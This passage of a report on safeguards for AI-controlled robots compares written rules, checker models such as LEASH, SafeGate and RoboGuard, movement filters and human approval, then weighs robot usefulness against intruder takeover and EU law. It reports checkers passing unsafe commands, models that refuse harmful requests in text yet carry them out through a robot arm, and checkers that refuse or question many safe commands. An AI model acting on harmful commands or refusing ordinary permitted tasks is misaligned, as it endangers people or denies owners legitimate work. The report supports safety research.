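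Even a strict list of permitted actions limits actions more than outcomes. The RoboRisk arm has a simple two-finger gripper, but it can drop a phone into a bowl of water just by picking up and putting down. To prevent that, the list would have to name objects and places as well. A reviewer can check the 20 permitted moves for 5 objects and 4 places one by one, but 50 objects and 20 places give 1,000 moves, and the owner will still want to move objects that aren't on the list.

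How much a list reduces the robot's usefulness depends on the model. Bagherieh and colleagues found that ready-made grasping and placing routines helped weaker models, while stronger models did best without them. They measured success, not harm, so their results do not show how many unsafe actions a list would prevent. A list also can't include tricks nobody has thought of, such as the one with the book.

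### Rules written in plain language

A robot's maker can put rules such as "never point a knife at a person" in the text that the model reads before every task. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind call such a set of rules a constitution. They generated rules automatically from hospital injury reports and images of risky scenes, then tested them on the first ASIMOV benchmark, which asks whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. With the best set of rules, the model agreed with people 84.3% of the time, but this figure does not show how many of the errors were missed dangers and how many were needless refusals.

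The length of the rules also matters. Short, general principles rely on the underlying model being well-behaved. Long, detailed rules held up better when the researchers made the model adversarial, but they are also more likely to forbid something reasonable.

A robot must also apply the rules to what it sees. In the second version of ASIMOV, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), models received a limit, such as the maximum weight the robot can lift, and had to point to suitable objects in a picture. The models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The best models recognised the likely injury in over 90% of written scenarios, but two of them did 27 and 40 percentage points worse on video.

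Newer models follow rules much better. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) reproduces figures from Google DeepMind's charts. Gemini Robotics ER 2 scored 97.9% for following safety instructions, up from 47.2% for the version released a few months earlier. It scored 93.0% in a test of noticing people within a metre, up from 51.1%. Google DeepMind ran these tests on its own product, and the figures do not show how many harmless requests the model refused.

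A score of 93% is good for a model but poor for a safety function, whose failures engineers count per million hours. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that its models' tendency to stop when people approach is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), says that customers should not use the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transport. The safety controller should therefore still limit speed and force, and a hospital should not use this model to deliver medicine.

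*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that models that refuse a harmful request in text do not always refuse it when they control a robot. The study used small samples and one wording per task, so it is better evidence that this difference exists than of how large it is. A maker should test refusals on the robot itself.

### A second model that checks plans

LEASH, the safeguard that Zhu and colleagues built, combines written rules with a second AI model that can block the first. The second model gives a safety score from 0 to 1 to the instruction, to each proposed action, and again before the gripper opens or pours. The arm proceeds only if

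score > threshold.

If an action fails, the planning model has to propose another or give up. These are the results for the simulated tasks, without and with LEASH:

| Planning model | Harm or risk of harm | Safe success | Safe but not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% → 0% | 79.0% → 80.8% | 9.8% → 19.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% → 1.4% | 72.1% → 78.6% | 9.4% → 19.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% → 5.8% | 75.0% → 79.7% | 15.9% → 14.5% |
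| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% → 12.7% | 23.2% → 51.1% | 15.6% → 36.2% |

"Safe success" includes refusing a harmful request. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows a drawback that is not visible in the researchers' headline figures. With GPT-6 Astra, LEASH eliminated the harmful runs, but most of them seem to have become unfinished tasks rather than successes. The checks added under 2% to the running time of the two GPT models in the top rows.

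Part of the improvement comes from the written rules, which both the second model and the planning model are given. The second model caught only about half of the harmful requests in simulation. When the planning model was GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, it refused the rest. Gemini 4 Argon sometimes appeared to ignore the rules, which explains some of the remaining harm.

On the real arm, four of the five models each completed 11 of 13 tasks with LEASH and did no harm. This is a small sample, and a model that caused harm in 20% of runs would still cause none in 13 runs about one time in eighteen. All four models failed the same two tasks, which were moving a cleaver around somebody's hand and handing a person a small knife. Many owners would accept a robot putting the knife on the table instead, but a carer helping someone who can't reach the table would not.

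A checker that reasons more is slower. When GPT-6 Luna did the checking for GPT-6 Astra, safe success rose to 88.4%, still without harm. But each check took about 20 seconds, and a task needed at least ten checks.

A checker that does well on one test can do badly on another. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) reports that a checker called RoboGuard cut unsafe executions from over 90% to under 2.5%. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a test of 230 commands, the same checker accepted 39% of the unsafe ones.

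| Checker | Unsafe commands accepted | Safe commands accepted | Safe commands answered with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0% | 92.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with safety instructions | 0% | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with safety instructions | 0% | 12.0% | 79.5% |
| SELP | 26% | 85.5% | Cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 39% | 74.7% | Cannot ask |

Obi and colleagues designed SafeGate and also wrote the test. A language model first lists the hazards of a command, based on the task, the surroundings and the person. An ordinary program then applies a few fixed rules. It rejects the command if a severe hazard is unavoidable, asks a person if important information is missing, and otherwise permits the task under conditions that it keeps checking while the robot works. This program is small enough for a reviewer to read in full, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's advice. But the rules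 cannot address a hazard that the language model misses.

RoboGuard has a similar weakness. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) traced every harmful plan that RoboGuard missed to a mistake in the safety conditions its language model had written. The study also tested commands that mix a legitimate request with a dangerous one. Older checkers completed the legitimate part in only 16% to 20% of cases, while the study's own method completed it in 83.5% and let no harmful request through. A household robot's owner will probably get annoyed and switch off a checker that cancels a whole evening's chores over one bad item.

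### Filters on movement

A geometric filter checks where a robot moves, but not what it is trying to achieve. It can keep the arm inside a box, limit the length of each step or steer the arm away from obstacles. Zhu and colleagues point out that such a filter would let an arm lower a phone into water along a collision-free path. Their experiments do not measure how much harm filters prevent by themselves.

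Filters would probably help most with clumsy models. Part of the harm that GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 caused came from unstable movement, and both struck the table in trials on the real arm. A filter can also enforce another model's judgement. If the checker recognises a laptop, the filter can keep anything that holds liquid out of the space above it.

The main ability a robot loses to a filter is making useful contact with objects. AMP1 got hold of the book by pushing it, and used a spatula to sweep cubes into a line. A filter that forbids touching anything except the target would have prevented both actions, and one that permits touching would also need a force limit.

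The designer also has to decide who can restart the robot after a stop. The arm in Apple's trials halted when it detected an unexpected force, and the researchers gave the AI model a function to request recovery and continue. This suited a laboratory experiment, but in a kitchen the force might come from hitting somebody's arm, so a person should look before the robot moves again.

### Asking a person

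SafeGate and the two general models in Obi and colleagues' test could ask a person when they were unsure. GPT-4o did so for nearly half of the safe commands and Gemini 2.5 Flash for about four fifths. At the rates in the test, an owner who gave 50 safe commands a day would get about 24 unnecessary questions from GPT-4o, 40 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two or three from SafeGate. Sinha and colleagues warn that too many questions can overwhelm people and undo the benefit of having an autonomous robot. A tired owner may also start approving everything without reading it.

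Asking too seldom is also a problem. On the truly ambiguous commands, GPT-4o asked 91.3% of the time and SafeGate only 28.3%. "Bring the bottle from the fridge" is harmless if the bottle holds water, but a checker that guesses what it holds will sometimes be wrong. Both general models in this test are now old, and newer ones may strike a better balance. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions and asks for help when uncertain, but Parada's announcement gives no scores.

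A maker can reduce the number of questions by having the robot ask for approval only before actions that are hard to undo, such as pouring, cutting, unlocking a door or handing over medicine. The maker also has to choose where a person gives that approval. If the robot asks through a phone app, an intruder who has taken over the owner's account can approve the action from anywhere. A button on the robot requires somebody to be in the room, provided it is wired to the safety controller so that the main computer can't fake a press.

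## Weighing usefulness against exposure in industrial, service and consumer robots

A robot that waits for somebody to press a button before it pours or cuts is safer but slower. To decide whether the added safety justifies the delay, a buyer should weigh how useful the robot's abilities are to its owner against how much harm an intruder could do with them.

### Three versions of a hospital robot

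Suppose a hospital can choose between three versions of its delivery robot. The simplest drives fixed routes between the pharmacy and the wards. Another lets staff program new tasks, such as collecting blood samples every two hours. The most general has an arm and takes spoken instructions, so it can also restock shelves or bring a patient a drink.

All the figures in this example are invented. The value is what one robot saves the hospital in a year, after purchase and running costs. Subtracting the expected harm gives the net value:

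net value = value − (chance of takeover × harm)

| Version | Value (€) | Chance of takeover | Harm (€) | Expected harm (€) | Net value (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed routes | 30,000 | 1% | 50,000 | 500 | 29,500 |
| Staff can program tasks | 60,000 | 2% | 200,000 | 4,000 | 56,000 |
| Arm and spoken instructions | 120,000 | 4% | 2,000,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| The same, with independent limits | 105,000 | 4% | 400,000 | 16,000 | 89,000 |

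If the hospital can't limit the arm, it should buy the robot that staff can program. The arm and the spoken instructions bring in another €60,000 a year but add €76,000 to expected harm.

This result depends on an estimate of harm that nobody can make precisely. The hospital can avoid some of the difficulty by working out how large the harm would have to be to change its choice. The robot with the arm and the one that staff can program are equally good when the harm is

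(120,000 − 56,000) ÷ 0.04 = €1.6 million.

A safety engineer may not know whether a takeover would cost €1 million or €3 million, but may know whether it could injure several patients, which would put the cost well above the €1.6 million threshold. The same method works for the chance of a takeover. If the harm stays at €2 million, the robot with the arm is the better choice once that chance falls below 3.2%, which might be achieved by adding a login to one exposed service.

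The last row of the table adds limits that an intruder can't remove remotely. The arm has weak motors, the drug drawer has a separate lock that opens only with a nurse's badge, and changing the safety controller's settings requires a key. These limits slow the robot down and rule out some jobs, which costs €15,000 a year, but they reduce the expected harm by €64,000. With them, the most general robot is the best of the four.

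The limits don't have to work every time. If they hold in a share q of takeovers and do nothing in the rest, the net value is

25,000 + 64,000 × q,

which exceeds the €56,000 of the robot that staff can program when q is above about 48%. But if the limits are only settings on the robot's main computer, q is close to zero. The hospital is then left with €25,000, less than it would get from the robot with fixed routes. It has paid for the limits in lost usefulness and got almost nothing in return.

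The calculation also offsets injuries to patients and nurses with savings that go to the hospital. A reviewer should therefore set a separate maximum acceptable risk of injury before comparing net values.

### When a hundred robots fail together

Suppose a group of hospitals buys 100 robots with arms and no independent limits. If each robot has a 4% chance of being taken over, the expected harm is €8 million a year. The average is the same whether intruders must break into the robots one at a time or can take over all of them with one shared fleet credential, but with a shared credential the hospitals could suffer far more harm at once.

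If each robot has its own credential and the break-ins are independent, intruders take over about four robots in a typical year, and more than ten less than once in 300 years. If all 100 robots share a credential that has a 4% chance of leaking, nothing happens in 96 years out of 100. In each of the other four, intruders take over every robot and the group suffers €200 million of harm. A group that could budget for €8 million of harm every year might not survive a single loss of that size.

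Simpler robots have the same problem on a smaller scale. A hundred fixed-route robots that share a credential could together cause €5 million of harm, but they save only €3 million a year. With limits, the robots with arms could cause €40 million of harm, equal to nearly four years of their savings. These figures assume that 100 takeovers do exactly 100 times the harm of one and that sharing a credential does not make a leak more likely. The missing porters in the earlier hospital example and the Hookii mowers suggest that both assumptions are optimistic.

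Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026) includes a fictional scenario in which a munitions maker buys 100 humanoids for about half the price of an American alternative. Someone within Bluetooth range sends one of them into a restricted area, and the command spreads to every robot within ten metres. The company then withdraws all 100, and the factory produces nothing for weeks while human workers return. Recorded Future sells security monitoring, so it has a reason to choose a frightening example, but its advice to work out the cost of downtime before buying is sound.

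A buyer can also reject any option whose worst single event the organisation could not survive, however good its average outcome. Giving each robot its own credential is usually the cheapest way to meet this standard. Keeping enough staff or spare equipment to work for a week without robots also helps.

### What buyers choose

Factories, service businesses and households have adopted robots with different degrees of generality. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* and *Press Releases* (both International Federation of Robotics, 2026) give the sales for 2025.

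| | Factories | Service businesses | Households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots sold or installed in 2025 | More than 600,000 | Almost 250,000 | Almost 34.2 million |
| Usual programmability | Task programs | A few tasks, with routes and settings that staff can change | Fixed behaviours with settings |
| Who looks after security | Integrators and maintenance staff | Site staff and the supplier | Usually only the maker |
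| Common protection | Fences and separate networks | Slow speeds and safety sensors | Small, weak bodies |
| Common weak point | Few barriers inside the network | Many users, and strangers near the robot | The maker's cloud service |

The service and household figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, and the federation does not scale them up to the whole industry. They show that the sectors differ greatly in size, but they cannot be used to calculate precise market shares.

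### Factories

Factories want robots that can change jobs. The gripper maker OnRobot, for example, advertises that a factory's own staff can quickly move its system for stacking liquor boxes to a new product line.

A factory pays for more than the robot arm. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) puts the market value of a year's industrial robot installations at a record $16.7 billion, and Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) reports about 542,000 industrial robots installed in 2024. If both figures cover the same year, the average is about $31,000 per robot. The whole installation around the small ABB arm that Quarta and colleagues tested in 2017 cost about $75,000. These are different robots in different years, but the gap suggests that the equipment and engineering around an arm can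 easily cost more than the arm.

Figures for the cost of switching an arm to a new product are scarce, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose a factory launches a new product every year for eight years. A separate $75,000 installation for each product would cost $600,000 in total. If a programmer can adapt the first installation for $10,000 each time, the total falls to $145,000, a saving of about $57,000 a year. If a takeover would cost $1 million, programmability would have to raise the yearly chance of one by about 5.7 percentage points to cancel that saving.

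Actual losses vary too much to rely on one figure. Yair Attar of the security firm OTORIO told Communications of the ACM that a cobot incident could cost from a few thousand dollars to millions, and that victims often keep the details private. The benefits are better publicised. A promotional summary from the US trade association CTA (2026) gives a payback time of under a year for Universal Robots' arms. If a factory does recover its money that quickly, it can afford to spend some of the savings on security.

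Factories can also accept the risks of general programming because fences, separate networks and experienced integrators help to limit the harm. How well these safeguards work depends on how each factory sets up its robots, so the same arm can have very different attack surfaces in two factories. Michael Nizich of the New York Institute of Technology told the same magazine that some cobot installations have no remote login, while others give an outside user full access to the operating system.

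Better robots will replace the existing ones slowly. About 5 million industrial robots are in operation, so at the 2025 rate of installation it would take more than eight years to install that many again.

### Hospitals, hotels and warehouses

Businesses that buy service robots mostly choose narrow ones. Transport and logistics robots made up 47% of professional sales in 2025, or 117,500 units. Hospitality robots, used mainly to guide visitors, give information and provide telepresence, came second, and cleaning robots third. According to *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, Jurkat and colleagues, 2025), the market used to concentrate on specialised systems that did one task well at low cost, but investors are now putting large sums into multipurpose robots, mostly humanoids.

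Companies sold only about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, roughly one for every 17 transport robots. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters that many of them went to research institutions or to companies that use them to collect data for AI models. Carmakers are testing fewer than 100 each. Humanoids have general-purpose bodies, but the federation notes that most current uses are specialised and often need a person to steer the robot remotely.

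The federation attributes the slow sales to safety standards, the cost of training and maintenance, and the lack of a strong business case, but does not list the risk of takeover. Narrow robots sell better mainly because they are cheaper and more reliable, so their sales don't show that buyers have weighed controllability. If general robots become cheap, buyers may switch to them without considering controllability. Bank of America expects 90,000 humanoid shipments in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030, according to Reuters.

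Service robots are harder to isolate than factory arms. A hospital robot shares corridors with visitors, and nurses on three shifts need to use it, so the hospital can't put it behind a fence or give only one person the password. Many businesses also rent their robots, which is already the usual arrangement in the United States. A supplier that owns a robot and has to keep it running has good reason to want remote access. The hospital should ask for the safeguards that Yarbo later promised its customers, a log of remote sessions and the right to refuse them.

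A large choice of suppliers also brings the risk that a robot with a ten-year life will outlast the company that made it. Müller and colleagues were monitoring 944 companies that offered service robots, about 7% of them start-ups, and already saw some consolidation.

### Homes

Consumer robots are narrowly programmed mostly because a small machine that does one task is cheap to build. The main industry trends the federation lists are AI features and connections to smart home systems, which give attackers more entry points without necessarily increasing the number of tasks a robot can do.

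Makers of popular robots can spread the cost of security over many buyers. A €500,000 security review adds 50 cents to the price of each of a million robot vacuums, but €500 to each of a thousand humanoids. However, shoppers can see a vacuum's price and suction power but not how secure its login is, so a maker that skips the review can undercut one that pays for it.

A household also has no administrator to read security warnings or put the robot on its own network, so the maker has to do most of this work, usually through the cloud connection. That connection both helps and hurts security, as the Shark vacuums showed.

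### European rules that change the calculation

When a maker sells an insecure robot, its customers or their neighbours often bear the harm. Two European Union laws put more of that burden on makers, wherever they are based.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Makers must report exploited flaws and severe incidents under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive |
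| 11 December 2027 | The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act apply |
| August 2028 | Deadline for the European Commission to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation |

The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027, a date corrected from 14 January, according to IBF Solutions. Makers must design machines so that interference, including a cyberattack, does not create a hazardous situation, according to the law firm Gowling WLG's summary, *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026). The misuse they must foresee will explicitly include malicious acts by outsiders. New machines must also identify the software they need to run safely and keep evidence of every intervention in it, even authorised ones, according to Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*. After a suspected takeover, a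 hospital could use this record to find out what had changed.

The regulation excludes machines designed specially for military use, so it probably would not apply to the Vision 60. It also excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment, which probably includes most robot vacuums. Robot mowers are covered, according to Heute's *Mähroboter*. A mower that learns during use must never leave its working area, but owners of existing mowers don't have to do anything, and shops may sell stock that was already on the market.

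The Cyber Resilience Act applies to nearly all products that connect to a device or network, so it covers the vacuums too. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains that a product includes its app and any cloud service that the maker is responsible for and that the product needs for one of its functions. A maker would therefore be responsible for a flaw like the one in Hookii's message server. It must handle flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter.

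In the Act's recitals, the European Union expects consumer products to install security updates automatically unless the owner opts out, but it exempts products for industrial settings where an automatic update could disrupt operations. It also wants manufacturers to supply security fixes separately from new features where technically feasible. The owner of a simple robot could then fix its security flaws without making it more general.

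Since September, makers have had 24 hours to give an early warning of an actively exploited flaw or a severe incident, and 72 hours to send a full notification, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The rule would probably not have made SharkNinja act faster, since nobody has found evidence that criminals exploited the flaw in its vacuums. The reporting duty covers robots already on sale. The other duties will cover robots placed on the market before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* (2026). A hospital that buys a robot in early 2027 should therefore write the support period into the contract.

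In 2026, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI changed the rules for robots with AI by taking machinery out of the part of the EU's AI Act that applies directly to high-risk products. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that machine makers will have no equivalent AI rules until the Commission adds them, which could take until August 2028. A note from the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms that the amendments did not delay the Machinery Regulation.

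The gap matters less for some robots because the Machinery Regulation already requires an outside body to assess machines that rely on machine learning for a safety function. The maker of the hospital robot will need that assessment if a learned model decides when to stop for a patient, but may be able to do its own if an ordinary safety controller decides this and the model only chooses where to move. This gives makers of general robots a financial reason to adopt the same kind of independent limits that made the robot with the arm the best choice.

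### Who is responsible for a modified robot

Both laws can treat someone who changes a robot as its manufacturer. Under the Machinery Regulation, a substantial modification is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either added guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

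If a contractor fits an arm to the hospital's fixed-route robot, the modification is probably substantial, because the arm could crush a hand and its protective devices would have to work with the existing safety controller. If so, the contractor must declare on its sole responsibility that the robot meets the regulation. A nurse who programs a new collection time on the version designed to allow this has not substantially modified the robot, because the maker planned for such changes.

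The Cyber Resilience Act's test is broader, since a change in the robot's intended purpose or a higher security risk can be enough. But according to the text reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 22 CRA*, whoever makes the change counts as a manufacturer only if they also make the modified product available on the market. A hospital that alters its own robot and keeps it would seem to fall outside this rule.

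A maker can also turn a simple robot into a general one with a software update. If an update let the fixed-route robot take spoken instructions, and the original risk assessment had not considered this, the update would usually count as a substantial modification, and the maker would have to check compliance again. The EU reasons that "the addition of new features typically leads to a broader attack surface". This is true of features that accept new kinds of input, such as speech, but less so of new skills.

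Under these definitions, a maker that sells a generalist robot for any household task has to assess the risks of instructions that nobody has thought of yet. It can reduce this work by stating a narrow intended purpose for the robot, but then the buyer may have paid for abilities that the maker has not assessed. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, from July 2026, announces advice on substantial modifications and other questions, with 67 practical examples. The advice is not binding, so the first court cases may matter more.

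### Open and research robots

Developers of open robots can reasonably object that these rules favour locked products. A maker that lets owners install anything has more possible uses to assess than one that offers a few fixed functions. The Cyber Resilience Act has no exemption for small companies, so a five-person start-up selling an open robot arm has to provide updates for years, just like a large manufacturer. The cheapest way to comply may be to lock the robot, which would also shut out the researchers and owners who find its flaws.

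Several exceptions answer part of this objection. The Machinery Regulation excludes machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories. It also does not treat private owners as manufacturers when they modify their robots for their own use. The Cyber Resilience Act leaves out open-source software that nobody earns money from, and it lets developers release unfinished software for testing for a limited time. Repairs that change neither the robot's purpose nor its level of risk do not necessarily count as substantial modifications.

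The Act also makes developer editions possible. If a security requirement does not fit the nature of a product, the maker can justify leaving it out in its risk assessment and address the risk another way, such as by limiting the product to trusted environments. A university robot could then keep an open programming channel on an isolated laboratory network, but not in a public lobby.

A careful maker would do much of the remaining work anyway, such as adding a login and replacing a shared password. The objection is strongest for small companies that sell open robots, because the exemptions help them little and they have few customers to share the costs. A public fund for security reviews would help them more than a blanket exemption, which would also cover careless sellers.

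### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer should ask the maker for evidence that someone else could check.

| Question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|
| What could the robot do if an intruder replaced its software? | Measurements of the motors' greatest speed and force, and a list of every sensor and radio in the casing |
| How can an outsider reach it? | The maker's list of entry points, compared with a tester's scan and an inspection of the app |
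| Does one password or key work on several robots? | A tester's comparison of the credentials from two units, and an attempt to use one to command the other |
| Who can install software? | A test in which the robot refuses an altered file and an outdated one |
| Which limits would survive a takeover? | A tester with root access trying to exceed each one, away from people |
| What data leaves the robot? | A recording of its network traffic over several days, including while it is idle |
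| How fast does the maker repair flaws, and for how long? | The dates of past reports and fixes, and a support period in the contract |
| Does the planned use match what the maker assessed? | The stated intended purpose, and written confirmation of any planned change |
| Can the organisation work without the robots? | A timed drill in which staff remove the whole fleet and do its work |
| Would a narrower robot be enough? | A trial that records which jobs only the general version could do, and how often |

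Different people should collect the answers. Recorded Future suggests that engineers or security auditors check for built-in keys, that the network team watch for data leaving the building, and that the operations manager prepare for emergency removal. It also advises buyers to treat a maker's vague or unsatisfactory answers as a significant factor in the purchase. That seems fair if the buyer gives a small maker time to produce evidence it has never needed before.

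Some of this testing is expensive, but the hospital can estimate how much it is worth. Suppose it thinks the limits on the robot with the arm are equally likely to hold in every takeover or to fail in every one. That robot's expected net value is then €57,000, the average of €89,000 if the limits hold and €25,000 if they fail. This is barely more than the €56,000 for the robot that staff can program. If a tester could find out for certain before the purchase, the hospital would buy the robot with the arm if its limits held and the other one if they didn't, for an expected net value of €72,500. The test is therefore worth up to €15,500 per robot per year, or €1.55 million for a fleet of 100.
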